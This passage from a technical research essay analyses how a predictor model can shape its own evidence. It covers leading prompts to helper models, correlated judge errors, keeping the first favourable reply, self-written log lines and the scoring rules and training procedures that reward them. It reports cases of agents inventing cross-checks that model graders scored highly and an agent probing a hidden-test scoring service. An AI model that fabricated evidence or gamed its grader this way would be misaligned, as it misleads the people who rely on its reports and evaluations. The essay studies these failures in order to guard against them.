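Information can also return more slowly, through training data. The system releases an answer, someone publishes it, and the page enters the dataset for the next training run. Each run has a unique posterior for its own data, but the data now depend partly on what an earlier predictor released. Bengio and colleagues would record the page as a statement by a named source, which prevents a reader from mistaking it for a measurement. Their guarantee covers one run on one fixed dataset, and they leave the safety of agentic scaffolds and interacting predictors to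 later work. A single predictor that reads its own saved answers raises some of the same problems, because its successive calls can coordinate through those answers much as separate predictors could.

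## Tools that are themselves models the predictor shapes

A predictor can also query another language model and treat the reply as evidence. Suppose a second model, the helper, analyses a vibration recording of pump 7 made on 1 March and answers yes (faulty) or no (sound). The helper is right with probability 0.7 whatever the pump's condition. The likelihood ratio of a yes is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so a yes raises the probability of a fault from 0.5 to 0.7.

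This is correct if the predictor has not influenced the helper. In practice, the predictor often writes the prompt, supplies the documents and chooses which reply to keep. It may even have produced the examples that trained the helper. The reply can then depend partly on the pump and partly on what the predictor already believed, and a yes alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The prompt

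Suppose the archive has returned "faulty", so the predictor's probability of a fault is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and it includes this estimate in the helper's prompt. A helper that reasons correctly will combine those odds with its own evidence, reaching odds of 28/3 (a probability of 0.90) if the recording points to a fault and 12/7 (0.63) if it points to a sound pump. Both probabilities are above one half, so a helper that has to answer yes or no will answer yes in either case.

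The helper has made no mistake, but its yes gives the predictor no new information, so the predictor should stay at 0.8. If the predictor treated the yes as an independent opinion, it would move to 0.90. The predictor could avoid this problem by leaving the archive's result out of the prompt or by asking the helper for a probability instead of a yes or no, since an answer of 0.90 or 0.63 would reveal what the recording showed.

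Some deference to a stated belief can therefore be rational, and *BASIL* (2025) counts such a belief as evidence when measuring how much models shift in response. But models also defer to opinions offered without support. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's incorrect opinion 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

Whether a prompt changes a model's answer depends on how far it shifts the model toward another answer and how strongly the model favored its original one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured the shift separately in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the claim reduced the log-odds of the model's own answer against B. A claim that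 reduces the log-odds by 2 will overturn a lead of 1.5 but not a lead of 3, although the shift is the same. A helper that rarely changes its answer may therefore still return a distorted probability. Before post-training, every model they tested gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's, so this deference does not come only from training on human approval.

A helper model that can check the facts can still defer to a claim that contradicts them. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, asked four models to judge whether other agents had completed their tasks, and gave the judges tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. They then added a note claiming that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40 per cent of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. A panel of three models, one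 of which had also served as a judge, classified these reversals. For the two Claude judges, the panel attributed 67 to 75 per cent to over-trust, in which the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, asserting that an error was present had far more effect than asking the judge to check for one.

A predictor can also insert a guess into a request without meaning to influence anyone. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, had models answer factual questions by writing requests to helpers that could search the web. Asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its helper to find the release year of a song with that title. The helper returned the song's release year, 2015, instead of the novel's. For books published after its training data ended, GPT-5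 was right only 4 to 6 per cent of the time when it added the type of work to its requests.

### The documents

Documents can carry information about the pump, but the predictor's view can determine which ones the helper sees. If the predictor passes on three inspection notes that mention a fault and withholds four that do not, the helper's summary of the three may be accurate but still misleading, because it depends on the predictor's selection as well as on what the inspectors wrote.

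The predictor's own conclusions can also end up among the documents. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu (2026) studied helpers that inherit the full context of the model that launched them, including a conclusion the model has since abandoned. Some smaller helpers acted on the old conclusion even though their other documents contained the right answer. Labels can matter too. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents given identical numbers under different descriptions shifted their analysis or conclusions towards what they already believed about the topic described. A file named "readings from the faulty pump" might therefore influence a helper before it has read any numbers.

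### When several helpers agree

Suppose five helpers each analyse a different recording of pump 7, and all return "yes". If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio is (7/3)⁵, about 69, and the probability of a fault rises from 0.5 to 0.986. If the helpers are copies that always agree, the other four replies add no information and the correct probability is 0.7.

Cases in between call for the formula already used for correlated sensor readings, which *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives for yes-or-no replies. Let each of n helpers be wrong with probability p, and let the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

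p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With m independent helpers it would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of helpers:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4 no number of helpers can be worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

The formula matches the variance of an average, which does not determine how strong the evidence from a unanimous yes is. Suppose ρ is 0.4, so five helpers count as 1.9 independent ones. In one arrangement, all five repeat a shared answer with probability 0.4 and otherwise reply independently. A unanimous yes then justifies a probability of 0.76. In another, each helper separately decides whether to use the shared answer, doing so with probability 0.63. Every pair still has a correlation of 0.4, but a unanimous yes now justifies a probability of 0.85.

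The correlation must also be between errors, with the true answer held fixed, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out for repeated replies from one model. Two helpers with independent errors still tend to agree because both are usually right. If each has an accuracy of 0.7 and the prior is 0.5, their answers have a correlation of 0.16 even though their errors are uncorrelated.

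The errors of different language models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

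*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses.

| Models | Items | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
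| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 1,000 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 400 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five smaller open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 400 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate of unanimous mistakes would have been about 0.02 per cent. Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation between their errors, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. A predictor therefore cannot get independent opinions just by changing how it asks.

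A higher effective number does not guarantee a more accurate vote. In the comparison by Hossain and colleagues, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 per cent of the time, while a vote of the mixed group of eleven was right only 91.5 per cent of the time, because its smaller members were much less accurate.

Forecasts seem even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation would arise with any forecasters, because a surprising outcome makes them all wrong in the same direction.

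### Keeping the first yes

The predictor could query one helper up to five times and keep the first yes, instead of querying five helpers. If the tries are independent given the pump's condition, the probability of at least one yes is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 0.998, for a faulty pump and 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832, for a sound one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.998/0.832, about 1.2, which justifies a probability of 0.55 that the pump is faulty. A reader who sees only the yes and mistakes it for the reply to a single query would assign 0.7.

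The kept reply still depends slightly on the pump, but mostly on the predictor's decision to look for a yes. If it had looked for a no, it would have found one just as easily. This selection does less harm when the tries depend on each other. If the helper always repeats its first answer, asking again changes nothing, and a yes does justify 0.7. If the predictor rewords the question or switches models, the tries vary more and it can more easily find the reply it wants.

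*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested how the choice of model and prompt affects the conclusions of research that uses language models to label texts. By varying that choice, a researcher could make almost any conclusion look statistically significant, even when using only the best-performing models.

Selecting among replies can also improve an answer if the choice depends on which reply is correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and a majority vote on 84.3 per cent. Someone who could check the replies against the statutes would gain a lot from having all 15, but someone who kept the reply closest to their own opinion would mostly get that opinion back.

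### Training examples and a model's own text

A predictor can influence a helper before querying it. Suppose the predictor labels a thousand recordings from other pumps by its own rule that loud recordings indicate a fault, and an engineer trains the helper on those labels. The helper's reply about pump 7 still depends on that pump's recording, but if the predictor has already applied the same rule to the recording, the reply only repeats the predictor's conclusion. If the training examples include pump 7 itself, the helper may reproduce the predictor's label for that pump.

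Models trained in similar ways make similar errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in the random seed, and their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the group's effective number of judges by only 0.11.

The predictor may also call a helper model to check text the predictor wrote. A model may prefer its own text because that text is better. To separate this from bias, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference judgement of quality from the score a model gives itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally poor answer from a model of similar ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference, because a judge that cannot solve a problem will misjudge any model's answer.

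A judge model can favour another model just because the two make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. If a judge and the model it marks are wrong on the same 20 per cent of questions, and they choose the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, the judge accepts wrong answers on 12 per cent of all questions. If each chose at random among three wrong options, the figure would be about 7 per cent. On a leaderboard of 349 models, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy, architecture and other characteristics.

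The bias can extend to models trained on a judge's output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) treats this as contamination and measures it by training small models on data from several large ones, then having the large models judge the small models' outputs. So if a helper has learned from the predictor's text, its approval of that text is weak evidence.

### What a shaped helper can still add

A helper's reply can still be useful, because the helper may hold data that the predictor lacks or do a calculation that the predictor has not done. In experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues, models without tools answered 1 per cent of questions about recent facts correctly. When they had to delegate to helpers that could search, accuracy rose to 66 per cent, despite the distorted requests. Direct access to the same search tool gave 75 per cent, so delegation kept most of the benefit.

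Suppose the prompt suggests a fault, and the helper repeats the suggestion 40 per cent of the time and otherwise answers from the recording. The probability of a yes is 0.82 for a faulty pump and 0.58 for a sound one, so a yes raises the probability of a fault from 0.5 to only 0.59. A no lowers it to 0.3, exactly as it would without the suggestion, because the helper can only have got that answer from the recording. An answer that disagrees with the predictor is therefore still as informative as it would be without the suggestion, provided that the predictor doesn't discard it.

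Work on debates between models also suggests that a helper's own contribution is what matters. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that if a model's belief in the correct answer equals the average among the models it hears from, exchanging answers leaves its expected belief unchanged. The proof assumes that the models only count one another's answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) has each model also check the arguments itself, and shows that belief in the correct answer rises on average if the checks favour the truth. Results vary between models; in *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate improved on voting for Qwen3-4B but gained little for Qwen2.5-3B.

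Even a stated verdict can help. With the notes that Brown and colleagues added, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also corrected 30 per cent of the verdicts it had got wrong, and about a third of such corrections came from better investigation. Telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the harmful changes from 18 to 5 per cent, but it also reduced the helpful ones from 30 to 12 per cent. Even with this warning in the prompt, the judge's verdicts are not independent of the earlier ones.

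### What the record must contain

To weigh a helper's reply, a reader needs the exact prompt, the documents the helper was given, and a list of those the predictor considered but left out. The reader also needs to know which model replied and where its training examples came from.

The discarded replies matter just as much. If the record shows that the first yes came on the first try, the probability of a fault is 0.7. If it came on the second try, the earlier no cancels it and the probability is 0.5. On the third try the probability is 0.3, and on the fifth it is only 0.07. A single reply provides 0.082 nats of expected information about the fault. Five tries provide 0.135 nats if the reader can see them all, but only 0.056 nats, less than a single reply, if the reader learns only whether any of them produced a yes.

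Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that the software directing a group of models should treat each reply as a noisy observation with its own reliability. They warn that repeated calls can yield correlated evidence, and recommend giving such evidence less weight or withholding an answer when confidence is fragile. The software can estimate the correlation only if it has a record of which replies came from the same model, prompt and documents, and it can correct for selection only if it has the replies the predictor rejected.

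## What scores on the final answer reward

A predictor's reasons to keep honest records or write false ones depend on how its answers are scored. Log loss on the final answer does not score the tool calls that led to it, so whether a self-written record lowers the loss depends on who judges what the true outcome was and on anything else the scorer adds or subtracts.

The table compares several ways of scoring the pump log. The predictor always starts with a 0.5 probability of a fault, and the "Report" column gives its final probability. The last column shows the expected loss of the same report if only the workshop's finding counted. The log starts empty, except in the two rows where the predictor reads or overwrites an inspector's entry.

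| What decides the score | What the predictor does | Report | Expected score (nats) | Against the workshop's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Makes no call | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Workshop | Consults the archive | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Workshop | Writes "faulty" and gives it no weight | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Workshop | Writes "faulty" and takes it for an inspector's entry | 0.9 | 1.204 | 1.204 |
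| Workshop | Reads an inspector's entry | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Workshop | Overwrites an inspector's entry unread | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Last line of the log | Writes "faulty" | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| Grader model that trusts the log at 0.9 | Writes "faulty" | 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.204 |
| Workshop, minus 1 nat for a confident answer with a citation | Writes "faulty" and cites it | 0.9 | 0.204 | 1.204 |
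| Workshop, plus 0.05 nats per call | Consults the archive | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Workshop, plus 0.05 nats per call | Writes "faulty" and gives it no weight | 0.5 | 0.743 | 0.693 |
| Last line of the log, plus 0.05 nats per call | Writes "faulty" | 1 | 0.050 | Infinite |

### The workshop as resolver

When the workshop decides the outcome, consulting the archive lowers the expected loss by 0.193 nats, and making up a line and ignoring it changes nothing. A predictor that takes its own "faulty" for an inspector's entry reports 0.9, although the pump was faulty only half the time. Its expected loss is

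−0.5 ln 0.9 − 0.5 ln 0.1 = 1.204

Mistaking a copied line for new evidence can also leave the predictor with a worse expected score than making no call. If it consults the archive, copies the result into the log and then counts the copy as an inspector's entry, it reports 0.973 when the correct probability is 0.8. Its expected loss is then 0.744 nats.

Destroying evidence raises a predictor's loss only while the predictor still needs that evidence. Overwriting an entry before reading it adds 0.368 nats. If the predictor overwrites the entry after reading it, its loss stays at 0.325 nats, but whoever reads the log next must do without that evidence.

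So with an independent resolver, the score penalises a predictor for being fooled by evidence it manufactured, but not for manufacturing it. The Brier score ranks the choices in the same order, from best to worst: 0.16 after consulting the archive, 0.25 for no call and 0.41 for a predictor fooled by a line it wrote itself.

### A resolver that reads the log

Suppose the workshop is too busy to open the pump, and the scorer takes the last line of the log as the truth. The predictor can write "faulty" as the last line, report a probability of 1 that the pump is faulty, and get a loss of zero because its prediction matches the log. The same report would have an infinite expected loss if it were scored against the pump's real condition, because it gives probability zero to the pump being sound.

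This call manufactures evidence and also changes the answer that the scorer will use. The scored question is now what the log contains, so the footballer's trick is available again.

Another strictly proper score would not help. Let G(q) be the best expected score, with higher being better, when the recorded outcome is "faulty" with probability q. By a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, on which Oesterheld and colleagues also rely, G is strictly convex for every strictly proper score. For any q between 0 and 1, this gives

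G(q) < (1 − q) G(0) + q G(1) ≤ max[G(0), G(1)]

At least one of the two lines, "faulty" or "sound", therefore earns the predictor more than leaving the outcome uncertain.

The predictor has an incentive to write to the log even if the scorer rarely relies on it. Suppose the workshop opens every pump whose log is empty, but when the log has an entry, the scorer relies on it one time in ten and otherwise uses the workshop's finding. If the archive has returned "faulty", the predictor can write "faulty" in the log too, which raises the probability of a recorded outcome of "faulty" from 0.8 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Its expected loss falls from 0.500 to 0.471. Scored against the workshop's finding alone, a report of 0.82 has an expected loss of 0.502, so an operator who checked only the reports would hardly notice the change.

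A resolver can also leak information without anyone writing to it. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight combinations of language model and agent software on 100 research tasks drawn from published papers. One agent, based on GLM-5.2, could query the service that scored its classifiers on hidden test data. It wrote a program that used 128 calls to the service to try different thresholds and kept the ones with the highest accuracy. Those calls returned true information, so they count as gathering evidence, but the final score no longer showed how well the classifiers would do on new data.

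### A model as grader

Often no workshop exists, and a language model grades the answer instead. Suppose the grader reads "faulty" in the log, takes it for an inspector's entry and concludes that the pump was faulty with probability 0.9. It then gives a report r the loss it expects:

−0.9 ln r − 0.1 ln(1 − r)

The minimum is 0.325, at r = 0.9. With an empty log, the grader would stay at 0.5 and the predictor could do no better than 0.693. The made-up line gains the predictor 0.368 nats, the same as reading a genuine entry when the workshop is the resolver. Here the line misleads only the grader, because the predictor knows that it wrote the line.

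A grader that allows for made-up entries reduces this reward but may not remove it. Suppose again that the predictor writes half of all entries and always writes "faulty", and that the grader accounts for both facts. The grader's probability given a "faulty" entry is then 0.63, and a report of 0.63 has an expected loss of 0.657. This probability is correct on average over all "faulty" entries, but the grader still rewards each made-up one with 0.036 nats.

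Fei and colleagues describe a real case in which a grader rewarded an invented cross-check. An agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two historical texts on heredity and environment. The agent reported checking its coding of the texts against a catalogue of 30 passages from one and 14 from the other, but the code it ran contained no catalogue, only 21 features that it had scored itself. The grader, a language model that never compared the report with the code, gave the work 1.0 on every dimension. Like the line in the pump log, the catalogue came from the agent's own state but looked like a second source.

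Two more of their cases involve checks that could not have failed. Another run with DeepSeek V4 Pro fitted a model to the published decomposition temperatures of four compounds, then presented the close match to those temperatures as a result. The grader gave it 0.9 out of 1 for agreeing with the original paper's conclusion. In a chemistry simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 compared its main result with a control that gave exactly zero. It noted in its own review that the control had to give zero by construction, but it left the headline claim unchanged and received full marks.

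Some fabrications scored poorly. An agent that invented input data for a meta-analysis got 0.21, and one that cited a web page it had never retrieved got 0.14. We therefore can't tell from these examples how often this kind of grader rewards an invented check. They are also weak evidence about why the agents fabricated, because the agents never saw the grading criteria, and Fei and colleagues found almost no attempts to exploit a grader's biases.

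On 50 runs, a judge agent with access to the code, logs and data found 81 per cent of the failures that human experts had marked, compared with 64 per cent when the same model saw only the transcript. The judge agent also followed a detailed rubric, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference. Fei and colleagues argue that adding another score would only create a new target, and that the remedy is "verification the agent does not control".

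Graders may need more than a search tool. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that model judges of research ideas reward features of the text, and still do so when they can retrieve earlier literature. Finished reports usually don't record whether anyone checked each claim, or against what evidence. The paper recommends giving the judge that record.

### Paying for confidence and citations

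People who rate answers may prefer confident ones that cite a source. To model this, suppose the workshop still resolves the question, but the scorer subtracts one nat from the loss if the predictor gives one answer a probability of at least 0.9 and cites a record that agrees. A predictor that has consulted nothing has no record to cite, but it can write "faulty" itself, cite that line and report 0.9. Its expected loss is then 1.204 − 1 = 0.204, below the 0.693 for an honest 0.5.

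Without any information, the exaggeration adds 0.511 nats to the expected loss, so a smaller bonus would not make it worthwhile. The added loss is much smaller once the predictor has some real evidence. After the archive has returned "faulty", raising the report from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the expected loss only from 0.500 to 0.545. If the scorer required two agreeing records, the predictor could copy the archive's result into the log to get the second, and any bonus above 0.045 nats would make the exaggeration worthwhile.

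Checking that the cited record exists does not solve this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses a model to label citations as real, fabricated or unverifiable after up to three web searches, and tells it not to assess whether they support the surrounding claim. This is a reasonable way to find invented references, but a log line that the predictor wrote itself would pass because it exists.

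*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) treats support as a separate question and measures it against reference labels. It argues that a vote among several model judges cannot replace those labels, because a consensus still has no independent standard of truth. But the self-written line would also pass a test of support, since "faulty" supports the claim that the pump was faulty. To reject the citation, the scorer needs information about who wrote the line and why.

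### A charge for each call

Without a penalty for each call, writing a useless note scores the same as writing nothing. With one, writing nothing scores higher. With the workshop as resolver, the archive is worth consulting if the penalty is below 0.193 nats. A smaller penalty is enough to discourage less informative calls. The load test is worth 0.084 nats after the archive's result, so a penalty of 0.1 nats would stop the predictor from running it.

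No uniform penalty per tool call can deter a predictor from manipulating a shared resolver and still leave honest research worthwhile. Writing to the resolver's log gains 0.693 nats with one call, while the archive and an inspector's entry together gain 0.441 nats with two. A penalty large enough to deter the write would therefore deter honest research too. Under the grader that gives the log a trust level of 0.9, the made-up line and a genuine inspector's entry each gain 0.368 nats, so the same penalty deters the predictor from seeking either.

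The operator could penalize only writes. A penalty above 0.693 nats would stop the predictor from writing to the resolver's log and would not discourage archive queries, but it would also prevent the load test and honest notes.

Even a small penalty per tool call discourages note-taking. Suppose only the first session can reach the archive, and a second session has to answer. The first must query the archive and write a labelled note, and the second must read it. Together, these three calls add 0.193 nats to the score, so they are worth making only if the penalty per call is less than 0.064 nats. If each session is penalized for its own calls but only the second session's answer is scored, the first gains nothing from the note, and any penalty is a reason not to write it.

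### When a forecast moves its outcome

The theory of scoring rules covers forecasts that change events more fully than it covers forecasters who change evidence. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that companies that base decisions on internal forecasts can easily violate McCarthy's assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

Suppose a forecast r pulls the probability of an event a fifth of the way towards itself, so that the probability becomes

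f(r) = 0.875 + 0.2(r − 0.875)

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.875, with an expected Brier loss of 0.109. If the forecaster reports 1 instead, the event's probability becomes 0.9 and the expected loss falls to 0.1. The forecaster exaggerates because doing so makes the event more predictable, which lowers the expected loss by more than the forecast's slight inaccuracy raises it.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is typical. If forecasts influence events in a smooth, randomly chosen way, the report with the best expected score is almost never a self-consistent forecast strictly between the extremes. They also show that, for two outcomes and the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most L × |r − 0.5|, where r is the reported probability and L is the greatest rate at which the event's probability changes with the forecast. In the example,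 the bound is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the gap between the report of 1 and the resulting probability of 0.9. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on L can choose a strictly proper score that makes the error as small as desired, but the stakes must then be very uneven. In the construction that Oesterheld and colleagues use, accuracy must matter far more near two thirds than near one half. With L = 0.2, it matters about 11 times as much if the allowed error is 0.01, and about 17 billion times as much if the allowed error is 0.001. They prove that the stakes grow exponentially in this way for every score with such a guarantee. With three outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small, and when influence is weak,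 the smallest error that a designer can guarantee grows in proportion to L.

Chan examines whether audits could keep forecasters honest. In one of his models, the event's probability p moves to αr + (1 − α)p after a forecast r. An audit may catch a misreport, and the expected fine is (q/2)(r − p)²c, where c is the fine and q governs how likely the audit is to succeed. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's best report, when it lies between 0 and 1, is

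r = p + α(2p − 1) / (qc + 2 − 4α)

For p = 0.8 and α = 0.1, this is 0.838 without an audit, 0.817 when qc is 2 and 0.805 when qc is 10. A larger fine reduces the exaggeration but never removes it, because the expected fine is lowest at the honest report and so has zero slope there, while the gain from exaggerating has a positive slope. Chan proves that the same holds for every strictly proper score unless p is 0.5.

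The direction of the error depends on how people react to the forecast. In another of Chan's models, extreme forecasts push the event's probability back towards one half, for example when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory seems certain. Forecasters then do better by understating their confidence. Chan's solution is to combine a fixed payment with an audit, so only the fine depends on the report. But the audit requires some knowledge of p, and Chan doesn't know how to impose the fine on an algorithm.

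Forecasts can also affect which question is scored. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work on decision-making, restated here in terms of repairs. A manager chooses whichever of two repairs the forecaster rates more likely to succeed. The first works half the time and the second a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the manager chooses the first repair and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster rates the first repair at 0.2 and the second, correctly, at 0.25, the manager chooses the second and the expected loss is 0.19. The manager gets the worse repair, and the false forecast is never tested because the first repair isn't carried out.

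Conditional forecasts therefore make a correct answer possible, but they do not give the forecaster an incentive to provide one. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scores generally fail to create this incentive, and they offer two solutions. The manager can pay the forecaster according to the success of the chosen repair, which makes it best for the forecaster to recommend the first repair. If the manager knows that the success rates differ by more than 0.2, she can add a strictly proper score worth at most 0.2. This also makes it best to forecast honestly for the chosen repair, without changing which repair the forecaster prefers.

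The other solution is to score only the divergence, the part of the expected loss that comes from misreporting, by subtracting an estimate of the outcome's entropy (its variance, for the Brier score). Both forecasters in the example then have an expected score of zero, because each is right about the repair the manager carries out. This removes the reward for steering her to the easier question, but some opportunities to mislead her remain.

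### From moving outcomes to moving evidence

With the workshop as resolver, the distortion that Oesterheld and colleagues found does not arise in the pump log. The predictor reports after it has finished writing, and its report changes neither the pump nor the workshop's finding. The posterior remains the only best report, and would still be if the workshop distinguished three or ten conditions. Even when the resolver reads the log, the predictor's report agrees with what the scorer will record. The preference for predictable outcomes carries over to that case, but it affects what the predictor writes in the log instead of distorting its report.

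Chan's result about audits applies only in part. Writing a line to the resolver's log is a single act, so a penalty can outweigh the gain. If an audit detects one write in five, the penalty must exceed 3.47 nats for the expected penalty to exceed 0.693 nats. The auditor needs only a reliable history of edits, not the correct probability. But some influence is a matter of degree, as when a predictor asks an inspector a slightly leading question, knowing that a grader will read the reply. If the chance of detection grows with the square of the distortion, the gain from a small enough distortion exceeds the expected penalty, however large the penalty is, for the same reason as in Chan's model.

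A predictor can choose easier questions just as freely when the resolver is independent. Suppose it has both an archive result and an inspector's entry for each of many pumps. The two sources agree for 74 per cent of the pumps, where its expected loss is 0.124 nats, and disagree for the rest, where it is 0.617, so the average over all pumps is 0.252. If the workshop opens only the pumps logged as "faulty", the predictor can write "faulty" in the log where the sources agree and "sound" where they disagree. Its average loss on the opened pumps is then 0.124, although no forecast has improved and every finding is correct.

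Scoring by divergence is harder to transfer. A predictor that makes no call and reports 0.5 would score 0.693 − 0.693 = 0, and one that consults the archive would score 0.500 − 0.500 = 0. Writing to a shared resolver's log would no longer improve the score, and a predictor fooled by its own line would still lose 0.511 nats. But the predictor would have no reason to consult the archive, and it could overwrite an unread entry without penalty. Subtracting the entropy term makes sense when a forecast moves its outcome, because that term rewards manipulation, but a predictor that gathers evidence searches in order to lower entropy. To reward only honest reductions, a scorer would have to know which calls had revealed the outcome and which had settled it, and the final answer does not contain that information.

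## How the training procedure changes the incentive

A training procedure changes the predictor according to how its finished results compare on a score. Procedures differ in which earlier actions they reinforce when a result is good, so of two predictors trained on the same log loss, one can learn to write to the log while the other learns to leave it alone.

Suppose that on Monday the predictor reports a probability that pump 7 was faulty, and can also add the line "faulty" to pump 8's log. Writing the line carries a penalty of 0.05 nats. On Tuesday the log is read-only, and the predictor reports a probability that pump 8 was faulty. The scorer treats the last line of pump 8's log as the truth, or uses the workshop's finding if the log is empty. The predictor has no other evidence about either pump, so without the line its prediction loss is 0.693 nats each day. With the line, it can report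 1 on Tuesday and have zero loss that day.

| Training procedure | Loss with the write | Loss without it | Advantage of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised updates on a fixed dataset | Not compared | Not compared | None |
| Reinforcement learning on Monday's loss only | 0.743 | 0.693 | −0.050 |
| Reinforcement learning on both days' losses | 0.743 | 1.386 | 0.643 |
| Selection among copies by Tuesday's loss | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

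Supervised training uses past cases whose logs and outcomes are already recorded. Each update moves the predictor's reported probability towards the recorded outcome. Nothing the predictor writes now can change those logs, so it gets no credit for adding a line that would make a later question easier. It may still learn to add such lines by imitation if the dataset contains examples of people writing them.

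In reinforcement learning, the predictor takes actions during training, and the actions in better-scoring attempts become more likely. One common method compares several attempts at the same task with their average. If two of eight attempts include the write, the average loss is 1.23 nats, and the loss in those two is 0.48 nats lower. Training then reinforces every action in them, including Monday's answer, which did not contribute to the gain. If the method instead credits each action only with the loss that immediately follows, the write receives only a penalty of 0.05 nats.

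Selection can spread a habit without assigning credit to individual actions. Suppose a developer runs 100 copies, each with its own logs, and five of them happen to write the line. After each round, the developer replaces the 20 copies with the worst Tuesday loss with duplicates of the best 20. The number of copies that write the line rises from 5 to 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, even if the training inside each copy never changes the habit. If all the copies shared one log, the line would help them equally, and selection would no longer favour the ones that wrote it.

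*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks a parent, has it modify itself and adds the new agent if it still works. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), the chance of picking an agent with benchmark score s and c children is proportional to σ(10(s − 0.5))/(1 + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A childless agent that scores 0.6 is therefore 1.46 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.5. If some modification made agents leave files that raised their later scores, this rule would spread the modification, even if no one had noticed the files.

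### Why developers want credit to reach writes

Blocking all credit for writes would also stop a model from learning which facts are worth saving, because it can learn this only if later answers affect its training. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift from hand-written memory rules towards systems that use reinforcement learning to determine what an agent stores. In *Mem-α* (2025), a model reads a series of conversations and can insert, update or delete records after each one. Training scores the finished memory by how well a separate process answers questions from it, so writes from much earlier conversations can receive credit. *Memory-R1* (2025) trained a model to manage and use a memory with only 152 examples.

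Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* that a single final score is a crude way to credit memory writes, because it rewards irrelevant writes that happened to accompany a right answer and penalises good ones that accompanied a mistake. Their method splits conversations into chunks of about ten turns and asks questions about each chunk. The model makes eight attempts from copies of the same memory, and training compares them chunk by chunk, so one attempt can gain credit for its second write and lose it for its third. The best of the eight memories becomes the starting point for the next stretch of conversation, so the model learns from memories it has written itself. The trained model, which uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, averaged 55.5 per cent across four memory systems, against 54.6 for Claude Opus 5.

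In this method, the questions and reference answers come from the original conversations, and the models that answer and grade do not change during training, so inventing a record would rarely increase the reward. But if the scorer took its answers from the store, as with pump 8's log, the same precise credit would train a model to write whichever false line raised its score.

### Learners that change their own inputs

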